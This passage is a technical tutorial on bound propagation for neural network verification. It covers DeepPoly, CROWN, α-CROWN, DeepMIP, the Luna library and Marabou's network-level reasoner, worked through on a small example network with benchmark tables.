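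So a3 lies in [0, 3] and a4 in [−2, 2]. A verifier would otherwise get these ranges by intersecting Neurify's bounds with those of interval arithmetic. The third ReLU is always active, so b3 = a3. The fourth is unstable, and its two candidate lower bounds, 0 and a4, tie again. With 0 as the lower bound, b4 lies between 0 and a4/2 + 1.

DeepPoly computes the following chain for the output. The last column shows the bound it would get if it stopped at that line and inserted concrete bounds.

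| Upper bound on y | How it arises | Concretized |
|---|---|---|
| b3 + b4 | weighted sum | 5 |
| a3 + a4/2 + 1 | upper lines of the second layer's ReLUs | 5 |
| 1.5·b1 + 0.5·b2 + 1 | weighted sums for a3 and a4 | 5 |
| 0.75·a1 + 0.25·a2 + 3 | upper lines of the first layer's ReLUs | 5 |
| x1 + 0.5·x2 + 3 | weighted sums for a1 and a2 | 4.5 |

The bound y ≤ 4.5 is tighter than Neurify's 5 but still does not exclude 4.2. The lower bound on y is 0, which is exact. Singh and colleagues introduce DeepPoly with the same network but add 1 to the output, so they report a range of [1, 5.5].

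Back-substitution can lower the concretized bound even though each substitution can only raise the expression, a property that *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (Zelazny, Wu and colleagues, 2022) says can make the procedure look counterproductive. The bound can fall because concretization treats the variables as independent, which does less harm in earlier layers. In the table, the fourth line reaches its concretized value of 5 only if a1 and a2 are both 2, which no input achieves. The last line contains x1 and x2, which are independent.

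An earlier step of back-substitution can give a tighter bound than the final one. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre et al., 2020) therefore describes a version that concretizes at every layer and keeps the tightest bound.

### What deferring the substitution gains

The improvement from 5 to 4.5 comes from the order of substitution, not from DeepPoly's choice of lines. To see this, keep the same lines but replace a3 and a4 in the second row of the table with their upper expressions in the inputs, x1 + 2 and x1/2 + x2/2 + 1. This is how forward propagation would proceed. The result is

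y ≤ (x1 + 2) + (x1/2 + x2/2 + 1)/2 + 1 = 1.25·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 3.5 ≤ 5.

The loss occurs at b2, which raises a3 and lowers a4. Forward propagation has already replaced b2 with its upper expression in the bound for a3 and with 0 in the bound for a4, so it treats b2 as both large and zero. Back-substitution first adds the two coefficients, 1 and −0.5, and then replaces the remaining 0.5·b2 with a single upper expression.

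In general, when a neuron affects the output along two paths whose coefficients have opposite signs, forward propagation adds an error that back-substitution avoids. If both methods use the same lines, this error is the smaller absolute coefficient times the gap U − L between the neuron's upper and lower expressions. In this example it is 0.5 · (a2/2 + 1), which equals 0.5 at the input (1, 1). If the coefficients have the same sign, both methods give the same bound.

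The method in *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhong, Ta and colleagues, 2021) has the same loss on this network. To save time, it groups layers into blocks, stores the expressions that connect a block's end to its start, and jumps across the whole block during back-substitution. With the paper's output bias of 1, this raises the upper bound from 5.5 to 6.

Cancellation matters most when a property compares two outputs, as in image classification, where the score of the correct class must exceed every other score. In Singh and colleagues' version of the network, one output is b3 + b4 + 1 and the other is b4, and the property is that the first is always larger. Subtracting the concrete ranges [1, 5.5] and [0, 2] gives [−1, 5.5], which does not prove the property. DeepPoly instead adds a neuron for the difference and back-substitutes from it. The b4 terms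 cancel, leaving b3 + 1, which lies in [1, 4], so the property holds.

### CROWN and the choice of lower slope

Shortly before DeepPoly appeared, Zhang, Weng and colleagues published almost the same procedure, called CROWN, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). They wanted to certify how far an input can change before a classifier's answer might change, and did not start from program analysis. CROWN bounds each activation function between two lines. Layer by layer, it replaces each activation with one of its lines, chosen by the sign of the accumulated weight, until it has two linear functions of the input that bound the output. A binary search then finds the largest radius for which these bounds still guarantee the answer.

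Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, write that DeepPoly and CROWN give "numerically identical bounds". LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, also treat the two analyses as equivalent. Both analyses use the same substitution procedure and nearly the same rule for choosing slopes. CROWN's framework allows any lower slope between 0 and 1, but its standard choice minimises the same area as DeepPoly's. The two rules differ only when slopes 0 and 1 give equal areas, in which case CROWN uses slope 1.

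Trained weights rarely produce an exact tie, but the small network has ties at both ReLUs of its first layer. With slope 1, the lower expressions of b1 and b2 are a1 and a2. If the program concretizes only at the inputs, as CROWN's theorem does, the ranges of a3 and a4 widen to [−2, 3] and [−3, 3]. The third ReLU then appears unstable, and the final bound becomes y ≤ 0.6·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 3.9 ≤ 5, which removes the whole advantage over Neurify.

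Zhong and colleagues also use slope 1 in ties but avoid this loss. They keep 0 as the concrete lower bound of b1 and b2 and take the best candidate from all layers, which restores a3 to [0, 3] and a4 to [−2, 2]. Singh and colleagues reject combining slope 1 with a concrete bound of 0, because their proofs require the concrete bounds to contain every value that the two expressions allow, and with slope 1 the expressions allow negative values. However, 0 is still a correct lower bound for the real network, because a ReLU's output is never negative.

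A lower line can affect an upper bound directly or indirectly. LeCates and Wu describe the direct route, in which back-substitution uses a neuron's lower expression in the upper bound when its accumulated coefficient is negative. In the example, all coefficients in the chain for y stay positive, so the lower lines affect the upper bound only through the ranges of a3 and a4. Later tools optimise the slopes instead of fixing them by a rule.

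Zhang and colleagues measured the benefit of choosing the slope by comparing CROWN with its predecessor, Fast-Lin, which back-substitutes with parallel lines like Neurify's. They averaged the certified radius, measured as the largest change to any pixel, over 100 images. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN increased the average radius by 21%, from 0.00823 to 0.00997. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, it increased the radius by 26%. CROWN took roughly twice as long to run. One likely reason is that parallel lines give a neuron's lower and upper bounds the same coefficients, so Fast-Lin computes them only once.

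Salman and colleagues also write that Fast-Lin and Neurify produce the same results because they use the same lines. The small network is a counterexample if Neurify carries its expressions forward. With the parallel lines, back-substitution gives y ≤ 0.75·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 3.25 ≤ 4.5, whereas forward propagation gives 5, so the gain again comes from the order of substitution.

Salman and colleagues describe all of these methods as quick approximate solutions to one linear program, which maximises a neuron's value subject to the stored inequalities. Back-substitution is greedy because it picks a line for each neuron from the sign of one coefficient, without considering the other neurons. On the small network, an exact solver would not improve the upper bound of 4.5 on y. The inequalities, including both lower lines of each triangle, allow y = 4.5 at x1 = x2 = 1, with b1 = 2, b2 = 1, a3 = 3, a4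 = 1 and b4 = 1.5.

### What it costs

The pseudocode for CROWN in *Certified but Private* (2026) consists of two nested loops. The outer loop goes forward through the layers, and for each layer the inner loop goes back to the input. If every layer has N neurons, the program handles all neurons of a layer together as an N × N matrix of coefficients. Müller and colleagues count the operations as follows:

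- Passing the matrix back through one layer of weights is a matrix multiplication, which takes on the order of N³ operations. Passing it back through a layer of ReLUs takes only N².
- Layer k has about k layers before it, so its bounds take on the order of k·N³ operations.
- Summing over all n layers gives on the order of n²·N³.

Forward propagation computes each layer's expressions once from those of the previous layer, so the number of operations grows only in proportion to the number of layers, n. A forward step also takes fewer operations than a backward step when the network has fewer inputs than neurons per layer. With five inputs and layers of 50 neurons, a forward step multiplies a 50 × 50 matrix by a 50 × 5 matrix, while a backward step multiplies two 50 × 50 matrices, which takes ten times as many operations. If the number of inputs equals the layer width, the two steps take the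 same number of operations, and back-substitution is slower only because it needs more steps.

Some methods fall between forward propagation and full back-substitution. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) describes a relaxed CROWN that goes back only a few layers and then inserts already computed expressions in terms of the inputs. Going back a single layer amounts to forward propagation.

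The analysis can take prohibitively long on large networks. On Zhong and colleagues' machine, DeepPoly took around 40 hours to analyse one image on ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier. Müller and colleagues built GPUPoly, which runs the same analysis on a graphics processor. On an MNIST network with six layers of 500 neurons, the median time per image fell from 8.3 seconds to 9 milliseconds, although the two versions ran on different machines.

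GPUPoly is fast partly because it runs interval arithmetic first and does not back-substitute from neurons that this shows to be stable, since the ReLU rule is exact for them anyway. In the small network, a3 has the interval [0, 4], so GPUPoly would skip it and still obtain y ≤ 4.5. But an SMT-based verifier would benefit from the tighter bound a3 ≤ 3, because it lets the verifier deduce more about b4 from the output condition.

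An even faster method uses interval arithmetic for all hidden neurons and back-substitutes only once, from the output. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduced this method as CROWN-IBP. It requires the computation of running the network once, multiplied by the number of outputs. For full CROWN, the multiplier is the number of layers times their width. With ten outputs and ten layers of 500 neurons, the multipliers are 10 for CROWN-IBP and 5,000 for full CROWN.

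On the small network, CROWN-IBP would lose no precision, because interval arithmetic already gives the exact range of a4 and shows that a3 is never negative. Müller and colleagues tested how much precision it loses on larger networks. They counted the MNIST images for which each tool could prove that no pixel change up to a given size alters the classification.

| Network | Training | Images | CROWN-IBP | GPUPoly |
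|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,010 neurons, fully connected | normal | 9,844 | 0 | 7,291 |
| 88,000 neurons, convolutional | normal | 9,901 | 0 | 8,885 |
| 48,000 neurons, convolutional | for provable robustness | 9,703 | 5,312 | 8,809 |
| 176,000 neurons, convolutional | with CROWN-IBP | 9,820 | 9,332 | 9,338 |

On the normally trained networks, CROWN-IBP verified no images, while GPUPoly, whose bounds are as precise as DeepPoly's, verified most of them. This is probably because interval errors compound from layer to layer, making the linear bounds at the later ReLUs too loose for a single backward pass from the output to correct. The gap almost disappears on the network trained with CROWN-IBP, because that training favors weights for which CROWN-IBP's bounds are tight. There is therefore good reason to back-substitute from the hidden layers too when verifying normally trained networks, even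 though this takes more computation.

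## Where back-substitution loses precision and how it is tightened

DeepPoly's bound of 4.5 on the small network's output is 0.5 above the true maximum, too loose to refute the query y ≥ 4.2. In general, back-substitution loses precision in three ways. First, DeepPoly chooses the lower slope of each unstable ReLU by a rule that does not depend on the property. Second, it relaxes each ReLU separately, ignoring the values of the other ReLUs at the same input. Third, it adds upper lines that are each exact at some input, but there may be no input at which they are all exact. The third loss follows from the second but has its own remedy.

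### Fixed slopes and separate relaxations

In the earlier example, two ReLUs have the same pre-activation a in [−2, 2], so the difference between their outputs is always 0. Back-substitution replaces the first output with its upper line, a/2 + 1, and the second with its lower line, αa, which gives an upper bound of (1/2 − α)·a + 1 on the difference. With either slope DeepPoly can choose, α = 0 or α = 1, the maximum of this bound is 2. With α = 1/2, the a terms cancel and the maximum is 1. DeepPoly doesn't choose this slope because its rule compares relaxation areas at a single ReLU.

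However, no choice of slope gives a bound below 1. At a = 0, the triangle relaxation allows an output of 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second. Each triangle constrains only one neuron, so a verifier can exclude this combination only with a constraint that involves both.

Shmuel and Katz add such joint constraints to Marabou with a method called partial multi-neuron relaxation, which picks two or three unstable neurons from one layer and bounds weighted sums of their outputs. To tighten a bound, the method computes it for every combination of the chosen neurons' phases and keeps the weakest result, which holds in all cases. In their worked example, DeepPoly gives the output a range of [−0.15, 40.1], which is too loose to prove that the output is never negative. The joint constraints narrow the range to [0.1, 26.1], which proves it.

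### Optimising the slopes

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, turn the lower slopes into variables. Their method is now known as α-CROWN. It is sound for the same reason as DeepPoly, whose proof allows any slope between 0 and 1, and it works as follows:

1. Set the slopes by a fast rule such as CROWN's and run back-substitution.
2. Compute the derivative of the output bound with respect to each slope.
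3. Move each slope a small step in the direction that tightens the bound, and clip it to [0, 1].
4. Run back-substitution again with the new slopes, and repeat.

If L(x, α) and U(x, α) are the linear bounds that back-substitution produces for a given set of slopes, the method looks for

- the best lower bound: max over α of ( min over x of L(x, α) )
- the best upper bound: min over α of ( max over x of U(x, α) )

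Xu and colleagues mistakenly swap the outer maximum and minimum, but LeCates and Wu give them correctly. The inner problem is ordinary concretization, so only the slopes need to be searched.

In the subtraction example, the upper bound is 2 − 2α for slopes up to 1/2, so its derivative is −2. With a step size of 0.1, the slope moves from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.4, and the bound falls from 2 to 1.6 and then to 1.2. The next step overshoots to 0.6, where the bound is 1.2 again, so implementations gradually shrink the steps. The search can stop at any point because every set of slopes it visits gives a sound bound. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* describes DeepPoly as the special case with no steps and states that T steps require T full backward passes.

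With the bounds on hidden neurons held fixed, the best slopes give the same output bound as a linear program over the triangles. Xu and colleagues point out that α-CROWN can do better than the linear program. A linear solver has to treat the hidden bounds l and u as constants, because making them variables would make the problem nonlinear. In α-CROWN, the bounds on later neurons depend on the slopes in earlier layers, so a gradient step can tighten l and u and shrink the triangles. In the run that Xu and colleagues plot, the optimised bound soon became tighter than the bound from a linear program built on the initial hidden bounds. A new linear program built on the optimised hidden bounds was slightly tighter still.

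They also tested whether these bounds could replace linear programming in a search with case splits. On the deepest of three image classifiers for CIFAR-10, their verifier took 82 seconds per property on average and left 1.6% of the properties unsolved after an hour. BaBSR, a verifier that splits by the same heuristic but solves a linear program in each branch, took 2,855 seconds and left 54% unsolved. Their verifier explored about four times as many branches on average (1,439 against 365). Part of its advantage comes from running on a graphics processor, which the linear solver could not use, to bound hundreds of branches at once.

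Optimising the slopes has no effect on the small network. Even an exact linear program over the triangles gives no bound below 4.5. The slopes cannot shrink the triangles either, because the bound a3 ≤ 3 uses only upper lines and the range of a4 is already exact. All of the remaining error comes from adding the upper lines together.

### Detached bounds

The error first appears at a3, which equals ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2). Back-substitution gives it an upper bound of x1 + 2, but Zelazny and colleagues show that the tighter bound x1 + 1 is also valid.

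The upper line of the first ReLU is too high by 1 − |x1 + x2|/2, which is zero only at the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The upper line of the second is too high by 1 − |x1 − x2|/2, which is zero only at the other two corners, so the two lines are never exact at the same point. Their errors add up to 2 − max(|x1|, |x2|), which is at least 1 everywhere in the box. The verifier can therefore lower the plane x1 + 2 by 1 and it will still be a sound upper bound.

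Zelazny and colleagues call a linear bound detached if its error is positive at every allowed input. The upper line of a single ReLU is never detached, because it is exact at both input bounds, l and u. Detachment arises when a neuron sums several ReLUs, and it can grow with every layer back-substitution passes through.

### DeepMIP and MiniMIP

Their correction, DeepMIP, measures the gap and subtracts it. Let f be the weighted sum of ReLUs at some step of back-substitution, g the linear expression that replaces it, and E = g − f the error. Since f = g − E,

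max f ≤ max g − min E.

Ordinary back-substitution uses 0 in place of min E, relying only on the fact that E is never negative. DeepMIP computes min E with a mixed-integer programming (MIP) solver, which handles linear constraints where some variables must be integers. Here the integer variables encode each ReLU's phase as 0 or 1. The solver still has to split on these phases, but each problem contains only one layer of ReLUs, so it is usually far easier than the full query.

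For the output of the small network, DeepMIP finds two error terms:

- Replacing b4 with a4/2 + 1 adds the error a4/2 + 1 − ReLU(a4). It is zero at a4 = 2, so there is nothing to subtract.
- Replacing 1.5·b1 + 0.5·b2 with upper lines adds the error 2 − 0.75·|x1 + x2| − 0.25·|x1 − x2|. Its minimum is 0.5, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

The bound falls from 4.5 to 4, which is exact, and the verifier can answer UNSAT.

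A neuron in layer k requires k such minimisations for each bound, which becomes slow in deep networks. Zelazny and colleagues propose a faster variant, MiniMIP. It back-substitutes as usual until the expression contains only the ReLUs of the first hidden layer, then uses the MIP solver to maximise that expression directly. In the small network, the solver maximises 1.5·ReLU(x1 + x2) + 0.5·ReLU(x1 − x2) + 1 and again finds 4. Each bound requires only one MIP problem, whatever the depth of the neuron.

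MiniMIP misses any gap that arises in later layers. Zelazny and colleagues illustrate DeepMIP on a slightly larger network, with three inputs and three neurons per layer, where ordinary back-substitution gives an upper bound of 6.6. DeepMIP applies a correction of 0.4, all due to the second layer, and lowers the bound to 6.2 (the paper prints 6 because of an error in one fraction), whereas MiniMIP would leave it at 6.6.

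### The 2022 comparison

Zelazny and colleagues tested MiniMIP on four fully connected MNIST networks. For the first 1,000 test images, they tried to prove that no change of up to 0.026 or 0.015 per pixel alters a correct classification. This produced 3,829 queries, presumably because the networks misclassify the image in the other 171 cases. They compared MiniMIP with their own implementation of α-CROWN and with PRIMA, a verifier that relaxes groups of ReLUs jointly. The table gives the number of queries each tool proved, with its average time in seconds in brackets.

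| Hidden layers | Change per pixel | α-CROWN | PRIMA | MiniMIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 100 neurons | 0.026 | 207 (38) | 504 (123) | 581 (302) |
| 8 × 100 neurons | 0.026 | 223 (88) | 427 (252) | 463 (452) |
| 5 × 200 neurons | 0.015 | 349 (93) | 652 (222) | 709 (801) |
| 8 × 200 neurons | 0.015 | 308 (257) | 600 (462) | 625 (1,121) |
| Total proved | | 1,087 | 2,183 | 2,378 |

MiniMIP proved 62% of the queries, PRIMA 57% and α-CROWN 28%. The sum of MiniMIP's four average times was about 5.6 times α-CROWN's and 2.5 times PRIMA's.

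The comparison with α-CROWN is more informative because MiniMIP runs on top of the same code and differs only in the MIP step. It suggests that optimising slopes alone leaves much of the error on these networks. MiniMIP's advantage over PRIMA is modest and shrinks with depth, from 77 queries to 36 on the narrower networks and from 57 to 25 on the wider ones. This is expected, because MiniMIP corrects only the first layer.

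α-CROWN runs much faster on a GPU, but every tool in the experiment ran on CPUs, so the running times understate how fast it can be. α-CROWN also did not split any cases. A complete verifier could spend the extra time on case splits instead, and the experiment did not test which use of the time would prove more.

The strongest verifiers have taken that second route. LeCates and Wu note that α-CROWN underlies α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the top two tools in both 2024 and 2025 at VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists α-CROWN among the core techniques of α,β-CROWN, which combines it with case splits and with multipliers for the assumed phases. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN also passes the problem and the hidden bounds from α-CROWN to a MIP solver.

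### Luna

Both of those verifiers call auto_LiRPA, the most widely used implementation of α-CROWN. auto_LiRPA is written in Python, so it is awkward to call from a C++ verifier such as Marabou. In March 2026, LeCates and Wu published Luna, a C++ implementation meant to be embedded in other software. The α-CROWN algorithm leaves several implementation choices open, and Luna's are as follows.

The best slope for a ReLU depends on which neuron the program is bounding. For a pre-activation in [−2, 2], slope 0 gives the best lower bound on the ReLU's own output, while the subtraction example needs slope 1/2. Luna therefore stores a different slope for each backward pass that goes through the ReLU, and optimises the lower and upper output bounds in separate runs. It creates slopes only for neurons that remain unstable after interval arithmetic.

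Luna's gradient steps optimize only the output bounds. Hidden bounds usually tighten too, because the output bounds depend on them. LeCates and Wu chose not to optimize the hidden bounds directly, since the two goals can conflict and balancing them would require weights that suit every network. This is a drawback for an SMT-based verifier, which also uses hidden bounds to fix phases.

An optimization step that tightens the output bound can loosen a hidden bound, which may make stable neurons unstable again. Luna therefore keeps the best bound found so far and uses it whenever the new one is looser. Simply substituting the old bound would disconnect the slopes used to compute the new bound from the output and give them a gradient of zero, so Luna computes gradients as if it had used the new bound.

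In networks with skip connections, one layer can feed several later ones. Luna adds up the coefficients from all of them before substituting through that layer. Coefficients with opposite signs can then cancel before Luna chooses a linear bound, as they do at b2 in the small network.

LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on the 11 of 16 VNN-COMP 2025 benchmark sets that Luna supports. Each tool took 20 gradient steps and had 40 processor cores and 300 seconds per instance. The table shows six of the sets, with widths and times averaged over the instances that both tools finished.

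| Benchmark set | Width, Luna | Width, auto_LiRPA | Seconds, Luna | Seconds, auto_LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 867.42 | 882.90 | 1.41 | 6.19 |
| LinearizeNN (controllers) | 43.44 | 48.53 | 2.96 | 6.59 |
| TLLVerifyBench (lattice networks) | 207.98 | 213.18 | 18.63 | 45.03 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 4.63 | 4.62 | 44.88 | 136.59 |
| CORA (images) | 12,073.43 | 12,067.97 | 8.37 | 9.53 |
| MalBeWare (malware) | 5.42 | 5.42 | 4.26 | 5.30 |

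Luna's output ranges were narrower than auto_LiRPA's on five of the 11 sets, equal on four and slightly wider on two. The largest gain was about 10%, on LinearizeNN, and most of the others were below 3%. Luna finished 1,974 of the 2,004 instances and auto_LiRPA finished 1,887. On a GPU, both finished every instance, and Luna was faster on every set, typically by a factor of two to three.

Much of the difference in time on small networks comes from start-up. LeCates and Wu measured 0.53 seconds for Luna and about 4.8 seconds for auto_LiRPA on networks so small that the analysis takes almost no time. If these figures are subtracted from the processor times, auto_LiRPA is faster on five of the 11 sets, including CORA and MalBeWare. This comparison is rough, but it matters for a verifier that would start the library once and then call it at thousands of search states. For such a verifier, Luna's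 clearest advantages are that it links directly into C++ code and analyses the larger networks faster, as on CIFAR-100.

### Whether Marabou optimises its slopes

Descriptions of Marabou from 2026 indicate that its default analysis still uses fixed slopes. In March, LeCates and Wu called the integration of Luna into a complete verifier such as Marabou "ongoing work". In May, Shmuel and Katz named DeepPoly as Marabou's default method for tightening bounds. In July, Isac cited only DeepPoly for bound propagation in a Marabou tutorial. The code may have changed since these descriptions were written.

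Shmuel and Katz's own extension optimises slopes to shrink the region of inputs that the output bounds leave open. It uses these slopes only in a final round of linear programs that tightens the bounds before the first case split. After each split, Marabou goes back to plain DeepPoly because repeating the whole procedure would take too long.

Running α-CROWN at every search state would raise a similar difficulty. With the settings from Luna's tests, 20 steps for the lower bounds and 20 for the upper bounds, each search state would need about 40 back-substitution analyses instead of one. The tighter bounds would have to remove enough case splits to make up for the extra computation.

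## How Marabou builds and calls its network-level reasoner

DeepPoly works through a network layer by layer, but Marabou's solver works on a flat list of variables, equations, bounds and ReLU constraints. Marabou therefore has to rebuild the network from that list before it can run DeepPoly. It stores the rebuilt network in a component called the network-level reasoner.

### The flat query

In his Marabou tutorial, Isac writes a query as four items:

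- a vector V of variables
- a matrix A, with the requirement that A · V = 0
- a lower and an upper bound for every variable
- a list of activation constraints, such as b1 = ReLU(a1)

The small network has 11 variables: two inputs, four pre-activations, four post-activations and the output. Its matrix has five rows, one for each weighted sum, and the row for a3 encodes b1 + b2 − a3 = 0. The input box supplies the bounds on x1 and x2, and the negated property sets the lower bound of y to 4.2.

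The row for a3 is enough for a linear solver, which treats it the same way whether the network computes a3 from b1 and b2 or b2 from a3 and b1. Back-substitution replaces each neuron with an expression in earlier neurons, so it also needs the neurons' order, which the row does not record.

Reluplex derived all its bounds at this level, one constraint at a time. For example, the row for a3 gives a3 ≤ 4 when b1 ≤ 2 and b2 ≤ 2. Both b1 and b2 depend on x1, but x1 does not appear in the row, so a solver that uses each row separately cannot avoid the dependency problem.

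### From Reluplex to Marabou 2.0

Marabou appeared in 2019 as a new implementation of Reluplex. Its developers replaced Reluplex's external linear solver, GLPK, with their own version of the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear programs. They did this partly because translating queries into GLPK and extracting the results had slowed Reluplex down.

Marabou's developers also added network-level reasoning. The program stored the network's layers alongside the flat query and bounded each hidden neuron by linear expressions in the inputs, a method taken from ReluVal. When each program ran on four processor cores, Marabou still generally failed to beat ReluVal on ACAS Xu, and the developers concluded that Marabou needed more reasoning of this kind.

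The present design dates from Marabou 2.0, which Wu and colleagues described in 2024.

| | Reluplex (2017) | Marabou (2019) | Marabou 2.0 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear solver | GLPK | own simplex engine | own simplex engine or Gurobi |
| Bounds from the network's layers | none | symbolic bounds | seven analyses, DeepPoly by default |
| Procedure at each search state | Reluplex | Reluplex | DeepSoI |
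| Nonlinear constraints | ReLU | ReLU and maximum | more than ten types |

In Marabou 2.0, a module called the Engine coordinates the work. A preprocessor simplifies the query, the SMT solver searches and splits, and the network-level reasoner computes bounds from the layers. Another component passes problems to external solvers such as Gurobi.

### Rebuilding the network

A user can load a network from a file or add the equations and ReLUs by hand. In both cases the Engine receives a set of constraints, and a method named constructNetworkLevelReasoner infers the layers from them. On the small network, the inference can proceed as follows:

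1. The inputs x1 and x2 form the first layer.
2. Two of the five rows contain only one variable that is not an input. These rows define a1 and a2, and their coefficients are the neurons' weights.
3. The ReLU constraints on a1 and a2 define b1 and b2.
4. Two more rows now contain a single unknown variable each, so they define a3 and a4.
5. The remaining ReLU constraints define b3 and b4, and the last row defines y.

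Marabou stores the result as a directed acyclic graph. Each node is a Layer object that records the layer's weights, the layers that feed into it, and a map from its neurons to the variables of the flat query. The graph for the small network is a chain, but in networks with skip connections, several layers can feed into one.

The map is needed because the solver and the reasoner identify neurons differently. The solver numbers its variables consecutively from 0, so a3 might be variable 6, while in the graph it is the first neuron of the fourth layer. The preprocessor also changes the solver's numbering, because it merges variables it finds to be equal and removes constant ones.

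Some queries do not describe a layered network. For example, a query may contain b = ReLU(a) and a = b − 1. The values a = −1 and b = 0 satisfy both constraints, but each variable depends on the other, so neither can come first. If Marabou cannot infer a layered network from a query, it does not initialise the reasoner. The SMT solver can still decide the query, because its procedure is sound and complete for any set of linear and piecewise-linear constraints. Without DeepPoly's bounds, however, it may need more case splits.

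Because Marabou infers the layers from constraints, it can also analyse systems that are hard to describe in a network file. Wu and colleagues give the example of Decima, which schedules computing jobs with a graph neural network. Such networks are difficult to express in ONNX, the file format that most verifiers use. A user can instead enter Decima's constraints through Marabou's Python interface, and Marabou infers a feed-forward network with skip connections. In one study, Marabou proved that, for most of the job profiles examined, users cannot get a job scheduled earlier by misstating its requirements, but it found that they can for some profiles.

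A second example checks whether a robot can get stuck in an endless loop. The query contains k copies of the robot's control network, joined by equations that describe how each action changes the robot's state. Marabou treats the chain as one deep network that takes the initial state as input and returns the state k steps later. If the two states can be equal, the robot can repeat the same k steps forever.

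### The seven analyses

The reasoner offers interval arithmetic, symbolic bound propagation, DeepPoly/CROWN, tightening by linear programming (LP), forward-backward analysis, tightening by mixed-integer programming, and iterative propagation. The last four need an external LP solver. Marabou's README names Gurobi, which requires a licence, as the solver for LP tightening.

Tightening by linear programming minimises and maximises each neuron's value over the relaxation, as Ehlers did. The mixed-integer version can encode ReLU phases exactly, which gives tighter bounds but makes each problem harder to solve. Marabou speeds up tightening by linear programming by having the reasoner run the network on concrete inputs, which can show that some programs are pointless. If a pre-activation is positive for one input and negative for another, no sound bound over the input region can fix its phase.

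Forward-backward analysis also uses the output condition. Shmuel and Katz adapted it for the final step of their multi-neuron method. In their forward pass, each linear program contains only constraints on the current and earlier layers. In the backward pass, each contains only constraints on the current and later layers, so information from the output condition can reach the hidden neurons.

*Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) tested iterative propagation as a preprocessing step. On its own, it improved Marabou's performance only on UNSAT queries. Marabou solved more queries with both iterative propagation and a heuristic for choosing which phase to explore first than in any other configuration tested.

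Marabou uses DeepPoly by default, according to Wu and colleagues and the README. Its entry in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) also combined abstract interpretation with a specialised convex procedure. Marabou's developers describe this as a uniform strategy and entered the tool on 11 benchmark sets, from ACAS Xu to large image classifiers.

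### Which lines the symbolic option uses

Marabou still offers symbolic bound propagation, the method used in its 2019 version. Its papers and documentation do not make clear whether it uses ReluVal's constant, Neurify's slope or DeepPoly's rule as the linear lower bound for an unstable ReLU.

In 2019 the developers cited ReluVal for their symbolic bounds, and in 2024 Wu and colleagues cited Neurify. This suggests a change of method, but the developers may have changed the reference without changing the code, because Wu and colleagues also cite Neurify for the symbolic bounds of the early Marabou version they use as a baseline in their speed tests.

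The README covers only the default analysis and the linear-programming option. Marabou's Python documentation, which Isac calls outdated, lists settings for splitting and parallel solving but none for choosing a bound analysis. Answering the question requires reading the source code.

On the small network, the choice would change the upper bound on y. Carrying expressions forward gives y ≤ 6 with ReluVal's constants and y ≤ 5 with either Neurify's slopes or DeepPoly's lines. The default, DeepPoly's back-substitution, gives y ≤ 4.5 regardless of the choice.

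### Preprocessing before the first analysis

Every query first goes through the preprocessor, which repeatedly propagates bounds over all constraints. If this fixes the phase of a ReLU, the preprocessor replaces the ReLU with a linear constraint. In early versions this pass could take much of the running time, but a better data structure made it about 60 times faster in version 2.0.

On the small query, propagation of this kind fixes every phase:

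- As in the first section, the output condition gives b4 ≥ 0.2. In the same way, b4 ≤ 2 gives b3 ≥ 2.2, so the third and fourth ReLUs are active.
- The fourth ReLU now gives b1 − b2 ≥ 0.2. Since b2 is never negative, b1 ≥ 0.2, so the first ReLU is active.
- The third gives b1 + b2 ≥ 2.2. Since b1 is at most 2, b2 ≥ 0.2, so the second ReLU is active.

With all four phases fixed, y = (b1 + b2) + (b1 − b2) = 2·b1, which is at most 4. The linear solver can then return UNSAT without a case split or DeepPoly.

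Such deductions are much weaker in large networks. To bound one term of a sum from below, the preprocessor has to assume that all the other terms are as large as their bounds allow. With two terms the resulting bound is fairly tight, but with hundreds it is usually too loose to improve on the existing one. The small network is still useful for following the network-level reasoner if the reader ignores these backward deductions.

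For each ReLU, the preprocessor also adds an auxiliary variable s ≥ 0 and the equation s = b − a. For the small query, this raises the number of variables from 11 to 15 and the number of equations from five to nine. The solver can then assume the active phase by setting the upper bound of s to 0, and the inactive phase by setting the upper bound of b to 0. A case split therefore changes only bounds, so the simplex engine doesn't have to recompute its tables from scratch, as it would if the split added an equation.

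### How the solver and the reasoner exchange bounds

Each call to the reasoner consists of the same steps:

1. Marabou copies the solver's current bounds into the layers, using the map between variables and neurons.
2. The reasoner runs DeepPoly from the first layer to the last.
3. Marabou translates every bound that has become tighter back into a bound on a solver variable.
4. The solver uses the new bounds at once to fix phases or close the search state.

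Suppose the solver begins with the bounds from interval arithmetic. DeepPoly lowers the upper bound of a3 and b3 from 4 to 3, and that of y from 6 to 4.5. It doesn't change the range of a4, [−2, 2], which is already exact. This restricts y to [4.2, 4.5], so the query remains open, but any counterexample must lie in a much smaller range.

The solver keeps whichever bound is tighter, since neither source is always better. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* similarly says that symbolic propagation, on which Neurify relies heavily, becomes slower and less effective on deeper image networks with many inputs, whereas Marabou also tightens intervals by other means.

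The bounds that Marabou copies into the layers can be tighter than the input region alone would justify. For example, the solver derived b4 ≥ 0.2 from y ≥ 4.2. Shmuel and Katz call a constraint a valid lemma of a query if every solution of the query satisfies it. Such a bound cannot remove a real counterexample, but it does not describe what the network can compute on the whole input region.

### When Marabou calls the reasoner

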